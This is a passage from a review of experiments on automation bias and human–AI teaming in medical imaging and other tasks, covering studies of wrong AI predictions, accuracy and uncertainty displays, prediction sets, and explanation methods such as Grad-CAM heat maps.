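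### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, an average of 45 days apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present).

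The three inexperienced readers, all residents (doctors training as radiologists), made 30 ratings of the falsely marked arteries without seeing the marks and 30 with them. They gave 19 ratings of 1 (63.3%) when unaided and only 7 (23.3%) when they saw the marks. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 ratings of 1 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

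A reader who moves from 1 to 2 still thinks an aneurysm unlikely, so losing certainty did not always mean making a wrong diagnosis. But it did lead the residents to recommend more follow-up MRIs, for 21 of the 30 false alarms with the software compared with 9 without it.

The same residents also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readers that drop could be due to chance. The participants overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm, and by that standard the residents did better with the software, despite their automation bias.

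Kim and colleagues measured this bias only for false alarms. Many readers in the study assumed that the maker had tuned the software to catch nearly every aneurysm, and showed little concern about any it might miss.

### Misses on mammograms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues also tested cases where a detection tool missed a cancer in *Automation bias in action*, and published their full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial tool that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in 14 normal ones.

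On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from ten cancers to between five and six. Human readers had the most to add in these cases, and using the tool removed almost half of that contribution.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of the 14 normal cases unaided and 39% with the tool's false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided. Only two did so when the screen showed three marks from the tool, scored 35, 35 and 10.

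It seems odd that false alarms made readers less suspicious, but these normal mammograms may already have looked suspicious to them, as they had wrongly picked out most of them unaided. A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 may have reassured them, much as a middling score should sometimes lower a radiologist's estimate in the Bayesian account. The tool may also not have marked some areas that had worried them.

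Another possible explanation is that readers had become more cautious about recalling women by the second round, which was always the one with the tool. Recalling fewer women would by itself lead them to find fewer cancers and clear more normal cases. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having readers use the software on half of the scans in each session. A fall from 71% to 39% is large for a general shift of this kind, but the fixed order of the rounds means that such a shift cannot be ruled out as part of the cause.

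The eye-tracking data do not establish how the readers missed the cancers. On the cases the tool had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems small compared with a loss of almost half the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

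Eye movements can also change for the better. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions.

### From diagnosis to plan

A wrong prediction can also affect what doctors decide to do about a finding. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, each including the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case and chose a BI-RADS category and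 a plan, such as biopsy or routine screening.

Residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, their figures were 92% and 48%. Accuracy barely changed among residents in their fourth or fifth year, at 90.7% and 89.3%. When the estimate was wrong, the junior residents rated their confidence in it at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the senior residents. Many of the junior residents therefore had some doubts about advice they followed.

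Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that when the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right category, 19.4% of their plans followed the AI's error. They conclude that trainees may judge a lesion independently but then defer to the AI when deciding what to do about it. They report the reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations.

Their totals do not fit this. When shown wrong estimates, the residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 evaluations and the right plan in 101. If 18 of the right categories (19.4%) came with a wrong plan, the other 75 came with a right plan, which leaves 26 right plans that came with a wrong category. That is 17% of evaluations, not 4.3%, so a wrong category with a right plan was the more common mismatch. The residents also gave no answer before seeing the estimate, so nobody knows how many of the 18 wrong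 plans they would have chosen anyway. These problems affect the claim that plans are easier to sway than categories, but not the finding that the junior residents' accuracy fell.

The residents read text and saw no images, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a mark on a mammogram. It is more relevant to tools that give a single risk figure for a case.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

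Outside medicine, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge partly hidden pictures by the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

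In the statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as over-reliance by people who know a little about AI and overestimate their knowledge. But their measure counts switches after both right and wrong advice, so it shows how open people were to advice without showing whether they used it badly.

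In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check all the features, the adjusted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

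Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain this, though they did not test the cause. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, a score of 52% means that many members of the public were close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick to their answers. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

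Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. But the AI gave correct advice in only about half of the trials, so this would mean that participants rejected about 90% of it. Many participants must have been correct already. The 45% therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it, so it is not good evidence that they distrusted the AI.

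The aircraft experiments also tested the same advice from a person, a comparison that most medical experiments lack. The matched public switched in 12.1% of rounds after AI advice and 11.1% after a human analyst's, while the cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they were told it came from a human expert as when they were told it came from an AI. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

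### Does experience protect people?

In the experiments with mammograms, brain scans and written breast cases, less experienced doctors followed wrong predictions more often, but this does not prove that they used advice worse. A resident's own reading contains less information than a specialist's, so under Bayes' rule the resident should give the tool more weight. A resident who does this correctly will follow more of the tool's errors but also benefit more when it is right, as the residents reading brain scans did.

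Experience seems to help most against false alarms, which are easier to check than misses. The NHS readers fit this pattern, as they failed to catch many of the cancers that the tool missed, despite their long experience. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, which are failures to act when an automated system gives no warning. Taib and colleagues had no group of novices, though, so their experiment cannot show whether experience gave any protection against misses.

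The size of the error matters too. The senior residents in the written breast cases may have resisted the wrong estimates so well because an error of 33 points or more is easy to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment on heat maps in which researchers moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by only one category, to keep them plausible.

Some of the groups were also very small. The mammography experiment had five "very experienced" readers and the aneurysm experiment had three, so a single unusually stubborn or trusting specialist could change either result.

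### How the design affects the results

| Experiment | Where the wrong predictions came from | Share of cases with a wrong prediction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented | 12 of the last 40 | Right advice |
| Kim and colleagues | A marketed tool's false alarms | 10 of 20 | Unaided reading |
| Taib and colleagues | A marketed tool's misses and false alarms | 28 of 60 | Unaided reading |
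| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Invented | Half | Right advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Invented | About half of the cases with advice | Participants' first answers |

Sánchez objects that the mammography experiment with invented suggestions had an error rate far above that of tools in clinical use, and concludes that it shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect would be in practice. The objection is fair for misses but less so for false alarms. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If a tool caught 95% of them and wrongly marked 10% of healthy scans, then among 1,000 people it would mark 19 with an aneurysm and 98 without, so more than four in five marked scans would be false alarms. Radiologists who use such a tool get plenty of practice dismissing its marks. An experiment in which half of the marked scans are false alarms has, if anything,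 a lower share of false alarms than such a tool would produce.

Tools miss cancers much less often in practice than in these experiments, so a large drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers can still mean a small loss overall. Suppose a tool marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses 10. If readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, they find about three fewer cancers. They still find more overall if the marks help them find four more among the other 90. In the MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 Swedish women, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard reading, according to Sánchez. That result is compatible with the NHS readers' losses, because the trial counted all the cancers found and the losses were on cancers the tool missed.

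A high error rate can also make people more careful in an experiment than they would be at work, because repeatedly noticing mistakes makes them suspicious of the tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A radiologist could therefore be more likely to accept a given error in a clinic than in these experiments, even though the tool would make fewer errors there.

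Two of the experiments began by building trust. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct examples to "cultivate trust in the tool's accuracy". This probably increased reliance, but a run of correct suggestions followed by a batch of wrong ones is a reasonable imitation of hospital use, where staff come to trust a tool after good results and its performance can change later. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

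A real tool tends to fail on images that are also hard for people, such as a vessel loop that looks like an aneurysm, while an experimenter can attach a wrong prediction to any image. An invented error may therefore be easier to reject than a real one, or it may mislead people on images they would otherwise have found easy. Using a real tool's mistakes avoids this problem, but it makes it even more important to have people read the images without the tool as well, since they often get the same images wrong on their own.

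People can seem much less suggestible when predictions come from a real tool with no added errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents reread mammograms with a marketed tool. The residents changed their category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and their sensitivity for suspicious findings, judged against two experts' consensus, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But the residents could see their own earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes, and most of the tool's output may have given them no reason to change anything.

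None of these experiments had consequences for patients. Readers with nothing at stake may check less carefully, which would exaggerate over-reliance, and may call normal images suspicious more freely than they would at work. Without the tool, the NHS readers wrongly flagged 11 of the 14 normal mammograms on which it raised false alarms, whereas about 2% of all women in the Swedish trial were recalled. Part of this difference arises because the researchers selected those 14 cases for the tool's errors.

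Real consequences can also make people follow a tool more. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

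## Experiments that vary what users are told about a system's accuracy and uncertainty

In the experiments with wrong predictions, people had to judge for themselves when to doubt the AI. Other researchers have given participants information to help them decide. Some state one accuracy figure for the whole tool. Others show how certain the model is about the image on the screen, using a probability, a coloured bar or a list of possible labels.

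### Stating a tool's overall accuracy

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people from German universities whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Participants judged 48 pairs alone and 144 with a face-recognition model that labelled each pair "match" or "mismatch". The screen gave the model's accuracy as 95% for a third of these 144 pairs, 70% for another third and "unknown" for the rest. The same model made all the predictions and was right on about 93% of the pairs.

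With the model's help, people's odds of a right answer were higher than when they worked alone, by 36% when the model's accuracy was unknown, 34% when the screen said it was 95% and 19% when the screen said it was 70%. The differences among these three conditions could all be due to chance, so they don't give developers a good reason to withhold accuracy figures. A safer reading is that a high figure added no measurable benefit to the prediction alone, and that a figure that understated the model's accuracy may have reduced the benefit.

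Participants were about 19 percentage points less accurate on pairs with a wrong prediction than on pairs with a correct one, and less accurate than when they worked alone. On average, they accepted more errors when the screen showed 95%, but this could also be chance, because each person saw only three or four wrong predictions in each condition. The experiment does not settle whether a high accuracy figure makes people check less.

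Users also judge a tool by the results they see, not only by its stated accuracy, and a run of good results can mislead them. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Carragher and Hancock with two face-matching models of very different accuracy. Participants relied more on the better model even when they had not been told its accuracy, and those who knew the true figures did no better than those who did not. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, participants first completed a round in which every prediction was right and they received feedback on their answers. They then followed more of the later wrong predictions.

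### Accuracy labels on a choice of tools

An accuracy figure could be more useful to someone choosing among several tools. Erlei and colleagues tested their model of a market with good and bad tools on 330 lay people. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they either answered themselves or delegated to one of ten simulated tools, then learned whether the answer was right. The tools changed every time, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

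Some participants saw only the tools' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure for each tool. The table compares their choices with those of someone who only wanted to earn the most. The delegation rates are calculated from the experiment's counts and combine both groups.

| Share of bad tools | Best choice without accuracy figures | Best choice with them | Decisions delegated | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw the figures |
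|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Always delegate | Always delegate | 60% | 1.2 |
| 60% | Never delegate | Always delegate | 48% | 0.8 |
| 90% | Never delegate | Never delegate | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The accuracy figures had no measurable effect on how often people delegated, even in the middle row, where they should have changed the decision completely. They did affect which tools people chose. When people delegated, the odds of picking a bad tool fell by about 91% where bad tools were rare, 60% in the middle row and 55% where bad tools were common. People used the figures to choose between tools, but apparently not to judge whether a tool would do better than they would.

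Participants also learned little from the feedback. They overestimated the number of bad tools when such tools were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and their estimates did not improve much over the session.

Another 30 people faced markets in which nine of the ten tools were bad, but they saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. The good tool was much more accurate than they were, yet they delegated only 57.7% of decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but did not test these explanations.

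All these results pool the three tasks, and only the skin-lesion task used images, so the pattern for that task could be different. Erlei and colleagues also analysed each task separately. They found that people who could outperform the tools were less likely to delegate on the loan and review tasks, but they do not report the same for skin lesions.

The accuracy figures were also very misleading. Every tool was labelled as close to either 65% or 90% accurate, but all the bad tools were right only 15% of the time. Even the lower figure was above what people usually score alone. (One sentence in the paper says that bad tools were *wrong* 15% of the time, but the payoffs are based on their being right 15% of the time. The results also fit only this second reading, because tools that were right 85% of the time would have left much less to gain from full information.) Real accuracy figures can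 overstate how well a tool will perform on a buyer's own images, but probably seldom by this much. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people use a rough ranking than about how they respond to an accurate figure.

### Giving radiologists a probability for each finding

A radiologist using one tool to read one X-ray needs to know how far to trust that particular prediction. Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 radiologists much more information than participants in the face-matching and market experiments received. Before starting, the radiologists learned how the model worked and how its accuracy compared with radiologists'. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the model's output and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions.

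They then read X-rays from a set of 324 patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probability for each finding, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists provided the reference standard, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%.

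The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's score would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the reference standard.

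Distrust does not seem to be the reason. Only 16% of the radiologists considered the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either.

Clinical history did bring the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the reference standard. The five specialists had also seen the history, so this comparison somewhat favours radiologists who had it too. Still, the result suggests that radiologists have useful information that an image-only model lacks.

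The average effect of the AI was near zero because gains on some images offset losses on others. Advice helped when the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20% and hurt when it was roughly 20% to 60%. Too few X-rays had high probabilities to show a clear effect, so the good evidence that confident AI advice helps is limited to cases where the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was there.

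The log-odds model predicts this pattern for people who ignore the overlap between their own reading and the AI's. The pattern can arise even if they also give the AI too little weight, as these radiologists did (0.26, against 0.88 for their own reading). Agarwal and colleagues also tested the explanation by dividing the assessments into three groups according to how ignoring the overlap should affect them.

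| If a reader ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence looks | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the reference standard (0 to 1 scale) | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is, or just right | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Like evidence for the opposite answer | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The three observed changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. A perfect reasoner would have gained in every group, by about 0.08 overall, which is large relative to the average distance of 0.22. The perfect reasoner is a statistical estimate rather than an observed person.

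### Sending each X-ray to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists misuse middling probabilities, a hospital could decide in advance how to assign X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best assignment for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs. Each X-ray could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the AI's output, depending on the AI's score. The researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm does half as much harm as a miss.

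If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should read almost all X-rays alone. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read a larger share, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few X-rays should go to a radiologist with the AI. When the AI's advice improved the radiologists' estimates, the AI alone usually did even better, and the advice didn't save them any time. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more X-rays should go to a radiologist with the AI.

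The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist usually looks for several on the same X-ray, so letting the AI handle one of them might save little work. It also assumes the radiologists' errors are fixed, though training might reduce them. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI's score had determined which X-rays they received. The result is a good argument against showing every prediction to every reader, but weaker support for letting the AI read half of all chest X-rays alone, because it measures errors against a panel's opinion rather than patient outcomes.

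### Endoscopists who judged the AI's confidence from its behaviour

Doctors sometimes combine advice with their own judgment more successfully. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 short videos of growths in the colon and asked whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. In the first session, an AI tool only drew a box around the growth. In the second, at least two weeks later, it also displayed a diagnosis, which could change or disappear from one frame to the next. The researchers took the correct answers from laboratory examination of the tissue.

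The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Correct advice from the AI multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice cut those odds by nearly half. They followed its correct advice more than its wrong advice.

The screen never stated how certain the AI was, but the endoscopists seem to have inferred this from how steady its diagnosis was. The AI was right 91% of the time when they rated its confidence as very high and 67% when they rated it as very low. In the 1,524 cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time when they rated its confidence as very high and 28% when they rated it as very low. The switching rate varied much less with their own initial confidence, staying between 60% and 74%.

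Reverse causation may explain some of the difference between 28% and 89%. The endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session in which they gave their final diagnosis, so deciding to agree with the AI may have led them to rate it as more confident. The session with advice also always came second.

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists and the AI together outperformed either alone. Whether they outperformed the AI depends on how one scores the 14% of cases in which the endoscopists saw no clear diagnosis from it. The AI's accuracy is 72.9% if these cases count as errors and 84.9% if they are excluded. The lower figure is more consistent with how the endoscopists were scored, since their own "uncertain" answers counted as errors. But an endoscopist who copied the AI whenever it gave a clear answer would have needed to get only 52% of the remaining cases right to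 reach 80.2% overall.

The endoscopists therefore differed less from the radiologists than it first appears. Both groups moved towards the AI's predictions, and both missed some of the possible benefit. What they saw when the model was unsure may explain some of the remaining difference. Endoscopists saw a label that flickered or vanished, which is a natural reason to ignore it, while radiologists saw a middling number, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a finding. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody has yet compared the two displays on the same images, and the tasks and models also differed.

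### Why it is hard to predict who will benefit

The effect of AI assistance also varied widely among the radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reanalysed data from 140 of them on 15 findings. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points. Without AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

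Yu and colleagues could not use years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging or earlier use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. The group was varied enough that a strong pattern would have shown. Its members had 1 to 45 years of experience, and 73 of the 136 radiologists who answered the survey had used AI tools before (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*).

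Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either, although it can appear to when both are measured on the same X-rays. Suppose a radiologist has an unlucky day and misreads several X-rays that she would normally get right. When she rereads them with the AI, she will probably do better even if its advice is useless, so she will look like a weak reader who gained a lot. When Yu and colleagues used the same X-rays for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another, they could no longer distinguish the link from chance.

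This should make readers cautious about any report that the weakest performers gain most, if the researchers ranked people by their scores on the same images. It does not explain differences between groups defined by years of experience. Reverberi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 61% for less experienced endoscopists and by 15% for experts. In the experiments with wrong predictions, less experienced doctors followed more of the errors. If they also gain more from correct advice, the two effects could cancel out in an overall average like the one Yu and colleagues used.

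A better predictor may be how well people know their own reliability. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because people need to know their own accuracy as well as the adviser's to decide how much weight to give advice.

### Percentages and coloured bars

Most uncertainty displays put a number beside the prediction. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, tested one on 201 lay people who had to name the plant or animal in 32 photographs. Participants first chose from six labels without AI help and were right 36% of the time. They then saw the labels in the order the AI ranked them. Half also saw the AI's probability for each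 label, with a bar coloured from green for high to red for low.

Accuracy rose to 52% with the ranking alone and to 57% with the probabilities. Both groups were about equally confident, so those who saw the probabilities were less overconfident. But always choosing the AI's top label would have scored 59%. The averages don't show whether the five-point difference between the groups came from people following the top label more often or from spotting the images where it was wrong.

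In the third face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people judged 160 pairs of faces. On half of the pairs, they saw a percentage for the similarity of the two faces as well as the model's "match" or "mismatch". The percentage made them more certain of their answers and raised their accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. All of the improvement came from pairs the model got right. On the pairs it got wrong, they did slightly worse with the percentage, though that difference could be chance.

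The similarity percentage could help users spot possible errors, because most of the model's errors had values close to the cut-off between match and mismatch. But users would have to know that the cut-off was 60% to recognise a "mismatch" at 58% as a close call. Someone who assumed it was 50% might think the model had contradicted itself. Kokje and colleagues suggest that showing the percentage mainly increased trust in the model. A display that showed the distance from the cut-off might work better, but they did not test one.

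### Lists that contain the right label at a set rate

A model can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers. A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the right one at a rate the developer has chosen, such as 95%. Developers usually build these lists with a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, the developer runs the model on 1,000 labelled images that were not used in training and records the probability it gave to the right label each time. If that probability was at least 4% on 950 of the images, the tool will then list every label with a probability of at least 4%. A clear photograph might produce one label and a blurred photograph a dozen, so users can judge how uncertain the model is from the length of the list.

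The 95% is an average over all images. The lists might contain the right label for 99% of easy images and only 70% of hard ones. The guarantee also depends on new images resembling the 1,000 used to set the cut-off, which they might not if they come from a new scanner or a different group of patients.

Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a large online experiment comparing prediction sets with two simpler displays, the model's top label alone and a fixed number of its top labels. On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate than the others, and sometimes less accurate. On images unlike those the model had learned from, prediction sets helped somewhat, especially when they were short.

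This fits the theory that people weigh the effort of checking. A user given three labels has only three things to check, but a list of 20 leaves nearly the whole task. Unfortunately, unfamiliar images are also where the guarantee is least likely to hold. A short list for such an image could be helpful or could leave out the right answer, and users cannot tell which from its length.

### A reliability indicator for mammograms

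For a yes-or-no question such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, a prediction set can contain "yes", "no" or both, and "both" means that the model's prediction is inconclusive. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography tool, presented at a radiology conference in late 2026, that similarly sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. The tool shows uncertain predictions with a warning, whereas selective prediction hides them.

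Average sensitivity was 95% with the indicator (93% in the article's summary line), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The differences in specificity and AUC were not statistically significant. The comparison with unassisted reading implies that radiologists used the indicator in a test, and Manisha Bahl, one of its developers, told Hall that "larger reader studies are needed". The article doesn't give the number of readers or cases, but the test may have been small, since the three sensitivities match 57, 44 and 37 out of 60.

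The study also used an unusual mix of mammograms. Without AI, only 66.4% of the mammograms that readers called negative were free of cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, that figure would be above 99% even for readers who missed the same share of cancers.

The size of the gain suggests that the cases suited the tool. Radiologists were supposed to rely on their own judgment in the uncertain zone, and when they worked without the tool they found 61.7% of the cancers. If they did no better than that in the uncertain zone, they could reach an overall sensitivity of 95% only if the zone contained at most about one in eight of the cancers. The indicator would help less where more of the cancers are ambiguous.

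## Experiments on explanations: heat maps, similar images, concepts and text

A percentage or a coloured bar shows how certain a model is, but not what in the image led to its prediction. Developers therefore add explanations in the form of heat maps, similar past images, lists of named features or written reports. It is easy to confuse whether an explanation reflects what the model did with whether it helps people make better decisions. A heat map can be faithful to the model and still not help a radiologist, while a mark that an expert drew by hand might help her even though it has nothing to do with the model.

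### How a heat map is made

Many heat maps in medical studies come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks scan an image with small learned filters, and their last layers hold a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM combines the grids into a heat map for one label, such as "pneumonia", in four steps:

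1. Calculate how much the label's score would change if the value in each cell of a grid rose slightly, and average the results over the cells. This average is the grid's weight.
2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
3. Set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

The heat map is max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …), where each *A* is a grid and each *w* is its weight. Suppose a network has only two two-by-two grids, [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

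| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid (weight 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second grid (weight −0.2) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Heat map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The user sees a bright patch at the bottom right and a fainter one at the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues want to show only the regions that support the label, so they remove the negative totals, which are evidence against it. If the second weight were −0.4, the totals would be 0.5, −1.2, −0.4 and 1, and the heat map would look exactly the same, even though the label's score would drop from 0.175 to −0.025 in a network that averages the four totals to get it. Software also usually rescales the colours so that the strongest cell is always red, which makes weak evidence look like strong evidence.

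*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* points out that in networks of this averaging type, the map before step 3 is just the score spread out over the image. So a radiologist who is reassured because the score and the map both suggest pneumonia is counting the same evidence twice.

The map shows which parts of an image supported a label but not which features in those parts mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a map can highlight a cat without making clear why the network labelled it a tiger cat. On a chest X-ray, a bright patch over a collapsed lung could mean that the network detected the escaped air or the tube a doctor had inserted to treat the collapse. The grid is also coarse. In the original paper it had 14 by 14 cells, so on a film 35 cm wide each cell would be 2.5 cm across, larger than many lung nodules.

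Other methods change the image without examining the model's internals. LIME divides the image into regions, hides different combinations of them, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each region contributed. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any type of model. However, the model may behave strangely on images with missing pieces.

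### Similar images, concepts and text

A program can explain a prediction by example. It compares the network's internal numbers for the new image with those for past images, then shows the closest matches. It can also show typical images of the predicted disease. Users must still work out which similarities matter, since two X-rays may have similar numbers because they show the same disease or because they came from the same machine.

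Concept-based explanations name the features that supposedly led to a prediction. The mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* gave radiologists a set of clinically relevant attributes for each case, with numbers for how much each had contributed to the AI's suggestion. This comes closer to explaining why the AI made the suggestion, provided that the model really used the named features.

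There is often no guarantee that a written explanation reflects what the model relied on. *SGMCE* (2026) describes a system for identifying malaria species in blood smears. After a detector has found a parasite, a separate program measures 14 of its visual features. A language model (GPT-4o) then compares the measurements with rules based on World Health Organization guidance and explains why they fit one species better than the others. A microscopist can check this explanation against the slide, but the detector may have relied on something else, because the measurements come from the image and not from the detector.

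Unlike a heat map, a text explanation can plainly contradict the prediction. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) includes an example in which the diagnosis is "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed or airless lung), but the accompanying report never mentions it and describes a small pneumothorax instead. A doctor who reads the report will notice that something is wrong.

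### Does the heat map depend on the model at all?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that any heat map should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether the heat map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

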